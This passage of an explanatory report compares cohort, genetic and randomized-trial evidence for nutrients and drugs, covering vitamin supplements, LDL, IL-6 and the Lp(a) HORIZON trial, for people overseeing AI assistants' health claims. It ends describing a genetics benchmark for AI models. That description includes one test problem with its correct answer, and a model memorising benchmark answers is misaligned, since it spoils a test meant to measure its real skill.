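| Beta-carotene | Lung cancer: 0.87 for high intake | Suggests less lung cancer at higher blood levels | Lung cancer: 1.18 (1.03 to 1.36) in ATBC; 1.36 (1.07 to 1.73) in CARET, with vitamin A |
| Vitamin E | Lung cancer: 0.81 for high blood levels in ATBC | Hard to interpret, because some of the main variants also change blood fats | Lung cancer: 0.98 (0.86 to 1.12) in ATBC. Cardiovascular events: 1.05 (0.95 to 1.16) in HOPE. Prostate cancer: 1.17 (99% interval 1.00 to 1.36) in SELECT |
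| Selenium | Fewer deaths at high blood levels | Little or no effect on prostate cancer | Prostate cancer: 1.09 (99% interval 0.93 to 1.27) in SELECT |
| B vitamins | Heart disease: 0.89 for 25% lower homocysteine | Little or no effect of homocysteine on heart disease | Cardiovascular events: 0.95 (0.84 to 1.07) in HOPE-2 |
| Vitamin D | Death: 0.64 for high blood levels, in the NHANES study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Death: 0.99 per 10 nmol/L (Sofianopoulou and colleagues) | Death: 0.99 (0.87 to 1.12) in VITAL; 1.04 (0.93 to 1.18) in D-Health |
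| Omega-3 | Coronary disease: 0.87 for high intake | Hard to interpret, because the main variants also change omega-6 fats | Cardiovascular events: 0.92 (0.80 to 1.06) in VITAL; 0.75 (0.68 to 0.83) in REDUCE-IT; 0.99 (0.90 to 1.09) in STRENGTH |
| Multivitamins | No lower death rate among daily users in large American cohorts | None, since no variant imitates a multivitamin | Cancer: 0.97 (0.86 to 1.09) in COSMOS |
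| Folic acid | Fewer neural tube defects among babies of women who took it | Variants that impair folate processing raise the risk | Neural tube defects: 0.28 (0.12 to 0.71) in a British trial |

Even a randomized trial can mislead when the finding isn't the one it set out to test. NCI's *Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene Cancer Prevention (ATBC) Study* reports 32% less prostate cancer among men who took vitamin E, although the trial was mainly about lung cancer. That result helped justify SELECT, which found more prostate cancer among men who took vitamin E. SELECT used a higher dose and most of its participants didn't smoke, so both results could be right, but chance is a simpler explanation for at least one of them.

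In the trials, B vitamin tablets lowered blood homocysteine as planned but barely changed the rate of cardiovascular events. Genetic evidence also suggests that homocysteine is mostly a sign of risk rather than a cause of heart disease, which would have been a reason not to recommend the tablets.

The omega-3 trials REDUCE-IT and STRENGTH used the same dose in similar patients but got different results. REDUCE-IT tested purified EPA, one of the two main fish-oil fats, while STRENGTH tested a mixture of EPA and DHA. The placebo was also different, with mineral oil in REDUCE-IT and corn oil in STRENGTH. LDL cholesterol and a marker of inflammation rose in the people who took mineral oil, which may have made the omega-3 group look better by comparison. No trial has separated these explanations by comparing the effects of purified EPA and corn oil on heart attacks. An assistant that writes "omega-3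 prevents heart disease" omits the form and dose, which may determine whether the claim is true.

### Recent results

The COSMOS trial has produced several encouraging findings on multivitamins in 2026. In March, *Daily multivitamin may slow biological aging* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reported that multivitamins may slow ageing as measured by biological markers, with the greatest gains among people whose biological age exceeded their actual age. In October, *Multivitamin Supplementation Shows Promise in Slowing Biological Aging, COSMOS Trial Reports* (Pkhakadze, 2026) described a two-year delay in cognitive ageing among 5,203 participants and slower change in epigenetic markers, which are chemical tags on DNA. *Daily multivitamin may support healthy aging, suggests preliminary study* (O'Sullivan, 2026) covers an unpublished analysis in which people who took multivitamins for three years reported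 better physical functioning.

These results come from a randomized trial, so they deserve more weight than results from another cohort study would. The cognitive result matters most because people care about memory for its own sake. Nobody yet knows whether slowing an epigenetic marker with a vitamin tablet helps people live longer or stay well. Because the findings all come from the same trial, an overseer should count them as several tests on one set of participants rather than as separate trials.

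Older vitamin D trials are often criticized because most participants already had enough of the vitamin. A 2026 trial instead gave 4,800 units a day to young people who had both major depression and low vitamin D. According to Live Well News' *Vitamin D missed its target in depressed young people* (2026), depression scores after eight weeks were no better than on placebo, but anxiety scores were better. An assistant could easily recommend vitamin D for anxiety based on that result, but since depression was the main outcome, the anxiety result is a reason for another trial.

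### Folic acid

Neural tube defects, such as spina bifida, occur when the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord fails to close in the first month of pregnancy. Observational studies had suggested that women who took folic acid or multivitamins around conception had fewer affected babies. In a British trial reported in 1991, 4 mg of folic acid a day prevented about 72% of recurrences among women who had already had an affected pregnancy.

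The folic acid claim had advantages that most nutrient claims lack. The observational studies had measured the use of tablets at a particular time, and the trial gave tablets at that same time. The outcome was specific and appeared within months, so the researchers didn't have to wait decades or rely on a marker. The expected effect was also large, which made it harder to explain by modest confounding.

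### Matching cohorts with trials

Famous examples can be chosen to support either side, so a systematic comparison gives a fairer picture. *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence* (Schwingshackl, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) matched reviews of nutrition trials with reviews of cohort studies on similar questions. For 71 pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, such as death or a diagnosis, it divided the trials' risk ratio by the cohorts'. If the cohorts give 0.80 and the trials give 0.96, the result is 1.20, meaning that most of the apparent benefit does not appear in the trials.

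The average ratio was 1.09, which suggests good agreement overall, but the prediction interval, which estimates where the ratio for a new pair might fall, ran from 0.81 to 1.46. So if a nutrient is associated with a 20% lower risk (0.80) in cohorts, trials of it could plausibly show anything from a 35% lower risk to a 17% higher one.

Trials and cohort studies agreed much more closely when both examined the same thing. The same group found this pattern again in a second set of 66 pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, taking the trials and cohorts in each pair from a single review. The overall average was 1.04 (Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*).

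| What the trials changed, and what the cohorts measured | 2021 ratio | 2024 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Diet, and diet | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) | 0.93 (0.81 to 1.06) |
| Supplements, and supplements | 1.08 (0.98 to 1.20) | 1.07 (0.98 to 1.16) |
| Supplements, and diet | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.21) | 1.05 (0.92 to 1.19) |
| Supplements, and nutrient status, such as a blood level | 1.29 (1.17 to 1.42) | 1.20 (1.06 to 1.36) |

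The last row matters most for biobank claims, because biobanks hold blood samples and assistants often turn an association with a nutrient's blood level into advice about taking a tablet. In the 2021 data, the ratio for vitamin D and death was 1.41, compared with 1.04 for vitamin E and death.

The overall averages also understate the differences between cohorts and trials, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. When Schwingshackl and colleagues looked only at the 64 pairs in which cohorts suggested a benefit, the ratio rose to 1.12. In the 7 pairs where cohorts suggested harm or no effect, it was 0.89. In both groups, trial results tended to be closer to no effect. Some of this shrinkage would happen without any bias, since extreme estimates are usually due partly to chance. Assistants tend to report the most striking associations, so an overseer should expect at least this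 much shrinkage.

Cohort studies can also miss a benefit. For calcium in pregnancy, the trials' risk ratio for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure, was 0.46 times the cohorts'. An assistant that dismissed calcium because the cohorts showed little benefit would have overlooked a useful treatment.

In a third study, *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025) paired individual trials with individual cohorts and excluded pairs that compared different kinds of exposure, such as supplements with diet. They found an average ratio of 1.00 and described more than 80% of their 64 pairs as in high agreement.

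That description overstates the agreement. A pair counted as agreeing if its two results didn't differ significantly, and results from small trials rarely do. The trial and the cohort pointed in the same direction in only 32 of the 54 pairs with yes-or-no outcomes. About 70% of the trials and 74% of the cohorts had a risk ratio below 1, so shuffling the pairs at random would also give about 32 matches. Many of the true effects may be close to zero, in which case the direction is mostly noise and we shouldn't expect many more matches than that. Either way, an average ratio of 1.00 doesn't help much in predicting whether a particular cohort result will hold up.

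The quality of the underlying evidence limits all three studies. In the 2024 sample, 44 of the 51 reviews were of critically low quality by a standard checklist. In the 2025 sample, trials with a low risk of bias had risk ratios 1.27 times those of the better cohorts (0.99 to 1.64), though that figure is based on six pairs.

### Why the results differ

Cohorts that measure supplement use come fairly close to trials, with ratios of 1.07 and 1.08, while the largest gap is for blood levels. This suggests that the usual explanation, the healthy-user effect, isn't the main problem. If it were, the supplement cohorts should disagree with trials most, because supplement users are the health-conscious group. Healthy habits also didn't hide the harm in a cohort of 77,126 Americans, where long-term users of high-dose beta-carotene, retinol and lutein had more lung cancer, according to Reuters Health's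 *Long term use of high dose carotenoid supplements tied to lung cancer risk*.

That pattern suggests that a blood level often reflects a person's general health and habits, which a tablet doesn't change. ATBC gives the most direct evidence. Men who started with high blood levels of vitamin E had 19% less lung cancer, while men who took vitamin E tablets had 2% less, with a confidence interval that extended to a 14% reduction. Both results come from the same group of Finnish smokers over much the same years, so differences between populations can't explain the gap. The tablets contained synthetic vitamin E, which might explain it, but that seems a weaker explanation than health and habits.

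Dose and form clearly matter in some cases. Beta-carotene tablets raised blood levels far beyond the range that cohorts had studied, and the two large omega-3 trials may have had different results because they used different forms of the oil. But this explanation is easy to abuse, because someone can always propose a different dose after a trial fails. It is more convincing when independent evidence supports it, such as blood levels in the trial that fall outside the cohort's range.

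Another possibility, which Stadelmaier and colleagues point out in the 2024 study, is that trial participants may already have enough of the nutrient, while cohorts include people with a wider range of levels. This is a fair criticism of VITAL, where only about one participant in eight started with low vitamin D. It applies less well to beta-carotene. If the supplements helped only people with a shortage, the CARET participants with the lowest starting levels should have done better on them than the others, but *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* found no sign that the excess of lung cancer depended on the starting level.

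It is still partly unclear whether vitamin D helps people with low levels. The trial in depressed young people is evidence against a benefit in this group, but it lasted only eight weeks and provides no evidence on death or heart disease. The corrected version of the retracted non-linear MR study found no clear effect in people with low levels but couldn't rule out a modest one. A large trial confined to this group would be the obvious way to find out.

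Finally, *How reliable are randomised controlled trials* argues that trial findings aren't necessarily more reliable than cohort findings, because nutrition trials often last weeks or months and recruit people who are already ill or at high risk, while cohorts follow healthy people for 5 to 15 years. Short duration is a reasonable objection to many small trials, but it's less convincing for ATBC, which lasted long enough for beta-carotene to raise lung cancer rates, or for the Physicians' Health Study, which lasted nearly 13 years.

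Genetic evidence can help show whether a trial was too short, because inherited differences last a lifetime. If a lifelong difference in vitamin D has no visible effect on death rates, a longer trial is less likely to reveal one. Genetic evidence is less informative when it suggests a benefit that a five-year trial doesn't find, because the trial may have been too short or the genetic estimate may be wrong.

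### A starting probability for the next claim

Before reading an assistant's argument for a new nutrient, an overseer can use Schwingshackl and colleagues' data to estimate roughly how often similar claims have held up. Cohorts suggested a benefit in 64 of the 71 pairs and none in the other 7. Trials pointed towards benefit in 48 of the 71. Those 48 could include anywhere from none to all of the 7, so trials pointed the same way as cohorts for between 41 and 48 of the 64 apparent benefits, or 64% to 75%.

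That overstates the success rate, because a useless nutrient will still come out slightly below 1 about half the time. If every effective nutrient lands below 1 and the useless ones split evenly, then 64% would land below 1 when 28% are effective (28 plus half of the other 72), and 75% would when 50% are effective. So perhaps 30% to 50% of these apparent benefits were real, even if many were small.

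The figure covers whole diets and salt reduction as well as supplements, and supplements alone have a worse record. In the nutrient table above, only folic acid and one of the three omega-3 trials showed a clear benefit on the outcome listed. A starting probability of about 20% seems reasonable for a supplement claim based on cohorts that measured supplement use, and about 10% for one based on a blood level. Both numbers are judgements, and another overseer could defend 15% or 30%.

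New evidence then changes the estimate. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. If the assistant presents a result that is three times as likely when the supplement works as when it doesn't, the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. A second result counts in full only if it is independent of the first. Two cohorts that both measured blood levels share a weakness, and a cohort and a Mendelian randomization study might too if both concern levels far below what the tablet would produce.

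Overseers need to estimate the probability that a supplement does harm separately from the probability that it works. Beta-carotene and vitamin E both look harmful in at least one large trial in the table, and the cohort evidence gave little sign of this in either case. An overseer who considers only whether a supplement works or does nothing will be too willing to recommend it "just in case".

These figures are only a rough guide. Researchers presumably chose the more promising nutrients to test in trials, whereas an assistant that screens thousands of pairs will also propose claims with little biological support. For those claims, the right starting point may be closer to the 2% in the earlier example, where 20 of 1,000 links were real. The figures also treat a new nutrient as typical of a mixed group, but its dose, its outcome or the people concerned may make it unusual.

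Folic acid would have started with the same poor odds as the other nutrients. Low odds are a much better reason to withhold a recommendation than to abandon the idea, and a 20% chance of a large benefit is often worth testing in a trial, especially when the outcome appears quickly.

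## From a genetic estimate to the likely effect of a treatment

A Mendelian randomization (MR) estimate comes from comparing people who have differed genetically since conception, while a treatment changes adults for a few years. Using the genetic estimate to predict the treatment's effect is called effect-size extrapolation. An assistant does this whenever it turns an odds ratio per standard deviation into a number of deaths that a drug or supplement would prevent. The prediction can be badly wrong even if the genetic variants meet every condition for a valid instrument.

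### How a correct estimate can mispredict

Timing is the most obvious problem. Some exposures matter only at a certain age. Variants that make people taller do so while their bones are growing, so a drug that copied those variants would not make a 60-year-old taller. Other exposures cause damage slowly, and five years of treatment can undo only part of it. A genetic estimate could also understate a drug's effect, because the body may have adapted to a difference it has had since conception but not to a sudden change.

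A treatment may also change the exposure much more than the variants do. In the earlier example, one copy of a variant raised a nutrient by 0.10 standard deviations (SD), so people with two copies differ from people with none by 0.20 SD. A drug might lower the nutrient by 2 SD. Predicting the drug's effect means extending a straight line to ten times the largest difference in the genetic data. If the nutrient does harm only above some threshold, most of that 2 SD change could bring no benefit.

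Two treatments can also change the same biomarker but have different effects on health. Hormone therapy lowers LDL cholesterol, yet women who took it in the randomized trial mentioned earlier had more heart disease. Using variants in the gene for the drug's target reduces this problem, although a drug can still have side effects that no variant mimics.

Genetic studies and trials also often include different people. A GWAS of heart disease mostly compares people who have the disease with people who don't, so its results are largely about what starts the disease. Trials often recruit people who have already had a heart attack, because these patients have more cardiovascular events to count. The cause of a first heart attack may matter less for a second, and these patients usually take several other drugs.

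Finally, chance may have exaggerated the genetic estimate. Suppose a variant's true effect on the log odds of disease is 0.02, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.005. To pass the usual GWAS threshold, the estimate must be at least 5.45 standard errors from zero, which is 0.027. An assistant that selects variants because they passed in the disease data, and then takes its estimates from the same data, will overstate this effect by at least 36%, an error known as the winner's curse. If the exaggerated estimate is instead of the variant's effect on the nutrient, the Wald ratio will be too small because it divides by that estimate. Using estimates from a separate dataset avoids both errors. But an assistant that ranks hundreds of MR results and reports the largest reintroduces the winner's curse, however carefully it chose the variants.

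### LDL cholesterol

LDL cholesterol is the best case for measuring the gap between genetic estimates and treatment effects, because it has good genetic estimates and many large trials. In 2012, Ference and colleagues combined nine variants in six genes and estimated that each mmol/L of lifelong lower LDL reduced the risk of coronary heart disease by 54.5% (95% confidence interval 48.8% to 59.5%). The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' 2010 analysis of statin trials found 24% fewer major coronary events per mmol/L reduction in LDL, after about five years of treatment.

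To predict the effect of a larger reduction, the overseer multiplies the relative risks. A 54.5% reduction leaves 0.455 of the risk, so two mmol/L leave 0.455 × 0.455, or 0.207. (Doubling the percentage would give a reduction of 109%, which is impossible.)

| LDL reduction | Predicted from genetics | Predicted from statin trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mmol/L | 54.5% lower risk | 24% lower risk |
| 2 mmol/L | 79% lower risk | 42% lower risk |

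If 100 of 1,000 people would otherwise have a coronary event, a 2 mmol/L reduction would prevent 79 of those events according to the genetic estimate, and 42 according to the statin trials.

The ratio between the two percentages is 2.3 in the first row and 1.9 in the second, so it depends on the size of the reduction. Logarithms give a ratio that doesn't, because multiplying risks is the same as adding their logs:

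ln(0.455) ÷ ln(0.76) = −0.787 ÷ −0.274 ≈ 2.9.

On the log scale, a lifelong difference in LDL has about 2.9 times the effect of the same difference produced by a statin in later life. This ratio could plausibly be from about 2.4 to 3.3, counting only the uncertainty in the genetic estimate.

A recent trial of evolocumab, a drug that lowers LDL by blocking PCSK9, provides a check on the genetic estimate. ACC (2026), the website of the American College of Cardiology, describes a subgroup of 3,655 patients whose LDL fell to 52 mg/dL on the drug, compared with 111 mg/dL on placebo. The difference is 59 mg/dL, or 1.5 mmol/L. For that reduction, the statin trials predict 34% lower risk and the genetic estimate predicts 70%. Over a median of 4.8 years, the drug reduced heart attacks, ischaemic strokes and coronary deaths by 31% (hazard ratio 0.69). The p-value of 0.009 implies a confidence interval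 of roughly 9% to 48%, which includes the statin prediction but not the genetic one.

An overseer can't divide every genetic estimate by 2.9, because the ratio varies even for LDL. *Association of LPA Variants With Risk of Coronary Disease* (Burgess, Ference and colleagues, 2018) used a different genetic score and found about 45% lower risk per mmol/L, which makes the ratio 2.2. No simple rule produces the ratio either. If the benefit depended only on years of exposure, 60 years of lower LDL would have 12 times the effect of five years. The 2.9 reflects how quickly LDL builds up in artery walls, how much of the damage is reversible, and how the patients and outcomes differed between the studies.

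Those things vary from trait to trait. A drug that prevents blood clots starts working within hours, so its ratio could be close to 1. Folic acid works around conception, and decades of extra folate beforehand may add little. For adult height, the ratio would be infinite, since treatment at 60 does nothing.

### Interleukin-6 and ZEUS

Blood levels of C-reactive protein (CRP) rise and fall with the inflammatory signal interleukin-6 (IL-6). In 2012, the IL6R Genetics Consortium reported that each copy of a common variant in the IL-6 receptor gene was associated with 7.5% lower CRP and 3.4% lower odds of coronary heart disease. Other MR evidence counts against CRP as a cause of heart disease, so the likelier explanation was that weaker IL-6 signalling protects the heart and that CRP only reflects the strength of that signalling.

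The ZEUS trial tested a drug based on this idea, ziltivekimab, an antibody that binds to IL-6. In the trial, 6,376 patients with atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, chronic kidney disease and signs of inflammation received monthly injections of either ziltivekimab or a placebo (Campbell, 2026, *ZEUS*). Novo Nordisk (2026), which makes the drug, reported a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11) for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined. IL-6 and CRP both fell as expected. More people had serious infections on the drug than on placebo, and there was no difference in deaths.

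An assistant that extrapolated from the genetic finding could have predicted that the drug would reduce heart disease by 61%. In an earlier, smaller trial, the dose used in ZEUS reduced CRP by about 88%, which on the log scale is 27 times the change from one copy of the variant. The prediction assumes that the effect on heart disease would grow in the same proportion.

ZEUS refutes that prediction but not the genetic finding. Its confidence interval includes a 12% reduction in events, which is about the effect of four copies of the variant. Nobody has more than two copies, so the genetic data couldn't show what happens when a drug blocks nearly all of the signal. The benefit may level off long before that point.

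Ziltivekimab also acts on a different molecule from the variant, binding to IL-6 itself rather than changing its receptor. Carriers have more IL-6 in their blood, so the variant and the drug have opposite effects on IL-6 but the same effect on CRP. CRP may therefore be a poor guide to whether they affect the arteries in the same way.

It is harder to argue that the treatment came too late or was too short. RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, describes the record of anti-inflammatory drugs in heart disease as mixed, but one success was the CANTOS trial, which tested a drug that blocks interleukin-1, a molecule that acts before IL-6 in the same pathway. At one dose, the drug reduced events by about 15% in less than four years in patients who had already had a heart attack. ZEUS patients also had kidney disease, so the comparison isn't exact. A trial of ziltivekimab in people who have just had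 a heart attack should report in the first half of 2027 and will show whether the choice of patients was the problem.

### Lipoprotein(a) and HORIZON

The second failure is more troubling for genetic prediction because the evidence beforehand was much stronger. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. Genes determine about 90% of the variation in its level, and about one person in five has a high one. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Phase III Lp(a)HORIZON*, the drug company Novartis calls high Lp(a) a causal risk factor while reporting that lowering it had not helped.

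The main instruments are variants in *LPA*, the gene that encodes the particle's distinctive protein. They produce large differences in Lp(a) levels between people, so a prediction for a drug, unlike the one for IL-6, doesn't have to go far beyond the genetic data. Burgess, Ference and colleagues estimated that each 10 mg/dL of lifelong reduction in Lp(a) lowered the risk of coronary disease by 5.8%, and that a drug would have to lower Lp(a) by about 100 mg/dL (71 to 137) to match the benefit of lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L. epocrates' *First major trial of Lp(a) lowering fails to cut CV events* (2026) gives a more optimistic estimate from a population model. In people who already had cardiovascular disease, lowering Lp(a) by 50 mg/dL for five years might prevent 20% of events, although the reduction needed to prevent that many could be anywhere from 27 to 138 mg/dL.

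Lp(a)HORIZON tested pelacarsen, a monthly injection that stops the liver from making the particle's distinctive protein. *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) reports that researchers randomized 8,350 people who had had a heart attack, an ischaemic stroke or symptomatic artery disease in the legs, and analysed 8,322. After a year, median Lp(a) was 64 nmol/L on the drug and 233 on placebo. Over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of the pelacarsen group and 12.1% of the placebo group died of cardiovascular disease or had a heart attack, an ischaemic stroke or an urgent operation to reopen a coronary artery. The hazard ratio was 1.02 (0.90 to 1.15).

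To compare that result with the predictions, an overseer first has to convert the 169 nmol/L difference to mg/dL. It is about 80 mg/dL, and the conversion is approximate because the particles vary in weight from person to person.

| Source of the prediction | Predicted effect of an 80 mg/dL reduction |
|---|---|
| Lifelong genetic effect, applied directly | 38% lower risk |
| Genetic effect, assuming Lp(a) works as slowly as LDL | 19% lower (15% to 27%) |
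| Population model for five years | 30% lower (12% to 48%) |
| **HORIZON's result** | **2% higher (10% lower to 15% higher)** |

Even the most pessimistic of these figures, a 12% reduction, lies just outside the trial's confidence interval.

### Testing the explanations for HORIZON

One suggestion is that Lp(a) fell too little. The average fall was larger than the population model required for a 20% benefit, but 35% of the pelacarsen group stopped the injections early, compared with 18% of the placebo group. If those 35% gained nothing from the drug, the 19% prediction would shrink to 13%, which is still outside the interval. A narrower outcome, which counted coronary deaths instead of all cardiovascular deaths, had a hazard ratio of 0.97 (0.85 to 1.12), and that interval includes a 13% reduction. So early stopping could hide a modest benefit, but not one as large as people had expected.

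A cardiologist quoted in NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) suggests that the HORIZON trial should have required higher Lp(a) levels at the start. However, the hazard ratio was 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15) in patients who began at 90 mg/dL or more. An ongoing trial of another drug, olpasiran, requires at least 200 nmol/L, a threshold that more than half of HORIZON's participants would have met.

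The trial may also have been too short. HORIZON's investigators suggest that a few years of lower Lp(a) may not bring the benefit that MR studies link with lifelong lower levels. But drugs that lower LDL show a clear benefit over the same period. ACC's *Effect of Evolocumab in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025) reports a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.65 to 0.86) in the full evolocumab trial, which lasted a median of 4.6 years. If Lp(a) works in a similar way but more slowly, HORIZON should have shown at least a hint of benefit. Steven Nissen, HORIZON's senior author, said that there was "not even a trend". The trial's length can therefore explain the result only if five years of treatment do almost nothing and the benefit comes later.

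Treatment may instead have come too late in the disease. The average participant was 60, and 77% had already had a heart attack. Perhaps Lp(a) helps to start the build-up in arteries but has little influence once the build-up is advanced. This fits both the trial and the genetic evidence, which is mostly about first events. Trials of olpasiran and another drug, lepodisiran, can test this idea because they include people who haven't yet had a heart attack or stroke. The lepodisiran trial should finish collecting its main data in 2029.

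Several experts thought participants' other drugs had left too little risk for pelacarsen to reduce. Gesund.at's *Pelacarsen senkt Lp(a), verhindert aber keine Herz-Kreislauf-Ereignisse* (2026) reports that 95% of participants took statins, more than half also took ezetimibe, and 11% took a PCSK9 inhibitor. Their LDL was very low, at about 65 mg/dL. Yet one in eight people on placebo still had an event, so many events could still have been prevented. The explanation would work only if Lp(a) were harmful mainly when LDL is high. That is possible, but Burgess, Ference and colleagues had found no sign of it when they compared people with different inherited LDL levels.

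Lp(a) could also be the wrong target. Ordinary confounding is unlikely to be the reason, since the variants are in the gene for the particle itself. But *LPA* variants also affect the size of the particles, and people with high levels tend to have smaller ones. If size or some other property causes the damage, a drug that reduces the number of particles could miss the cause. Pelacarsen could also have an unknown harmful effect that cancels the benefit, though the two would have to be almost exactly equal. Trials of drugs that lower Lp(a) by a different mechanism will help to settle whether it does.

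None of these explanations is established. "Too late" seems the most plausible, and "too small" and "starting level too low" seem the weakest. But an overseer should be wary of any explanation offered only after the result. People had the same information about the patients' age, treatment and Lp(a) levels before the trial, yet *What we can learn from “slam dunk” trials that failed* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes one expert as saying that colleagues had "uniformly expected" success.

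HORIZON's main result is about 25 times as likely if pelacarsen has no effect as if it reduces events by 13%. By the odds method from the previous section, someone who was 80% confident of the 13% reduction, and thought that no effect was the only alternative, should now be about 14% confident. This conclusion applies to pelacarsen in patients like these over about five years. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a lifetime of high Lp(a) causes heart disease.

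### Why genetic support still raises the odds of success

The two failures are compatible with the earlier figure of 2.6 for genetically supported drug mechanisms, because a large improvement on a low success rate still leaves many failures. Schwitzer, however, quotes an article in the medical news outlet STAT that treats the two failures as evidence against the promise that genetics would improve the odds of success in drug development.

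Suppose again that 10% of unsupported programmes succeed and 26% of supported ones do. Two supported programmes chosen at random would both fail 55% of the time (0.74 × 0.74), and two unsupported ones would both fail 81% of the time. Two failures are therefore only 1.5 times as likely if genetic support makes no difference as they are if it raises the success rate to 26%. The real evidence is somewhat stronger, since drugs that reach a final-stage trial have already passed earlier tests and usually have a better than 26% chance of success. But it still comes from only two trials, which attracted attention because they failed.

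The 2.6 figure comes from *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel and colleagues, 2024), which recorded whether a drug's target had a genetic link to the disease and whether the drug reached the market. A drug can reach the market with a modest benefit, so the figure also doesn't show that genetic estimates predict the size of a drug's effect. Minikel and colleagues found that the size of the genetic effect made little difference to the chance of success. Confidence about which gene was responsible mattered more. For genes known to cause inherited diseases, the ratio was 3.7.

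The average covers very different situations. When an inherited disease results from a missing enzyme, a drug that replaces the enzyme corrects the cause directly. Slowing a common disease of old age by changing one of its many causes is much less certain. An assistant that cites the 2.6 figure to support a new heart drug is applying an average from all of medicine to one of the harder cases.

Genetic evidence is a good reason to choose one target over another for a trial, but a much weaker reason to promise patients a particular benefit.

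### Checking a predicted size

In the earlier worked example, MR gave an odds ratio of 1.22 for a disease per SD increase in a nutrient. Suppose an assistant recommends a drug to lower the nutrient and predicts 18% less disease, which is the effect of lowering it by a full SD. The table corrects that prediction in steps. The dose, the risk and the spread of typical effects are invented.

| Step | Predicted change in disease |
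|---|---|
| The assistant's prediction, for 1 SD | 18% lower |
| Match the dose: the drug lowers the nutrient by 0.5 SD | 10% lower (5% to 14%) |
| Shrink the estimate by a fifth | 8% lower |
| Allow for a late start, if the nutrient behaves like LDL | 3% lower |
| Use a prediction interval | 28% lower to 31% higher |
| Convert to absolute risk, if 40 in 1,000 would get the disease | 1 fewer case per 1,000 (11 fewer to 12 more) |

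The overseer needs to know what 1 SD of the nutrient level is in ordinary units, and how much the proposed dose changes that level in people like those who would take it. The size of that change has to come from a study that gave people the treatment. Without such a study, the assistant cannot predict the size of the benefit. It is easy to make mistakes when sources use different units, as they do for Lp(a), or when one study measures the exposure on a logarithmic scale.

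**Range.** The assistant should state the largest difference in the exposure that the variants produce. Here it is 0.20 SD, so even the modest 0.5 SD change is 2.5 times as large. An overseer could accept a prediction for that change as a rough guide, with a warning. In the IL-6 example, the change was 27 times the effect of one copy of the variant, so the right answer was to make no numerical prediction.

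**Shrinkage.** The overseer should pull striking estimates towards zero, and pull imprecise ones further. Suppose that the true log effects of traits like this one typically have a spread (SD) of 0.10 around zero. The estimate's standard error is 0.05. The share to keep is

0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.8.

With a standard error of 0.10, the overseer would keep only half of the estimate. The spread should come from a large set of similar estimates, including null results.

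**Timing.** The 3% in the table is based on LDL's ratio of 2.9, used only as an illustration. Without trials of a closely related treatment, nobody knows the right ratio for a new nutrient. The assistant should show the result for several ratios, including the case where treatment in later life does nothing.

The confidence interval of 5% to 14% covers only the sampling error in the genetic data. A prediction interval should also cover the uncertainty in moving from a genetic difference to a drug. A rough estimate of that uncertainty can come from how much the results of different kinds of study have differed in the past. Schwingshackl and colleagues' prediction interval for nutrition trials and cohorts, 0.81 to 1.46, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the log scale. Applying that figure to the 3% prediction gives the wide interval in the table. Genetic studies might agree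 with trials better or worse than cohorts do, so a set of past MR predictions with known trial results would be a better source. The borrowed figure still shows that the uncertainty about the transfer can be much larger than the sampling error.

The assistant should also convert the relative reduction into an absolute one, the number of events prevented. In the full evolocumab trial, 8.0% of the placebo group and 6.2% of the treated group had an event, so the drug prevented about 18 events per 1,000 people.

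The evolocumab trial also shows that a biomarker can be useful even if lowering it doesn't help. TIMI, a research group that runs heart trials, divided patients by their Lp(a) level in *Lipoproteina Levels Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Benefit of Evolocumab* (2026). Over five years, evolocumab prevented about 25 coronary events per 1,000 people with lower Lp(a) and 37 per 1,000 with higher Lp(a). A doctor could therefore treat high Lp(a) as a reason to lower LDL more aggressively. The American Heart Association still urges everyone to have an Lp(a) test in *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026).

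Harms should be expressed in the same units as benefits. In HORIZON, 19 of 4,166 people on pelacarsen (almost 5 per 1,000) had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, compared with none on placebo. If the drug in the worked example had a similar risk, a predicted benefit of 1 fewer case per 1,000 would make it hard to justify for any but the most serious disease.

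## How well the assistants judge causation, and one AI finding audited

Checking the dose, timing and units of a prediction won't help if the assistant analysed the data wrongly. In June 2026 OpenAI released a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, that measures how often AI models get such analyses right.

### What GeneBench-Pro measures

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes 129 problems in genetics and related fields. Li and Ho simulated all the data, so they know the right answers. Six of the problems are classed as causal mapping, which includes MR, colocalization and fine-mapping (working out which variant in a region is responsible for a signal). Another six concern genetic associations and include problems involving overlapping samples and collider bias.

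The model receives data files, a brief description of the experiment and a precise quantity to estimate, but no instructions on which method to use. It has standard statistical and genetic software but no internet access. Each problem has 3 to 13 points (median 6) at which a plausible but wrong choice would change the answer.

In one problem, the model must estimate the risk that a couple will conceive a child with an inherited disease after one partner has tested negative for being a carrier. It has to separate real deletions in the gene from signals that resemble them, and estimate how often the test misses carriers in each ancestry group. It also has to average the other partner's risk over everyone on a list of potential partners, because those who took the test are a selected group. The correct answer is about 2.8 in 1,000. A model that uses only the tested partners gets the wrong answer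 even if it handles the laboratory data perfectly.

A run passes only if every graded number falls within a set tolerance. Models also write a short explanation of their reasoning, which isn't scored. Li and Ho ran most models ten times on each problem, and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's "Pro" versions five times. The overall pass rate is the average across problems.

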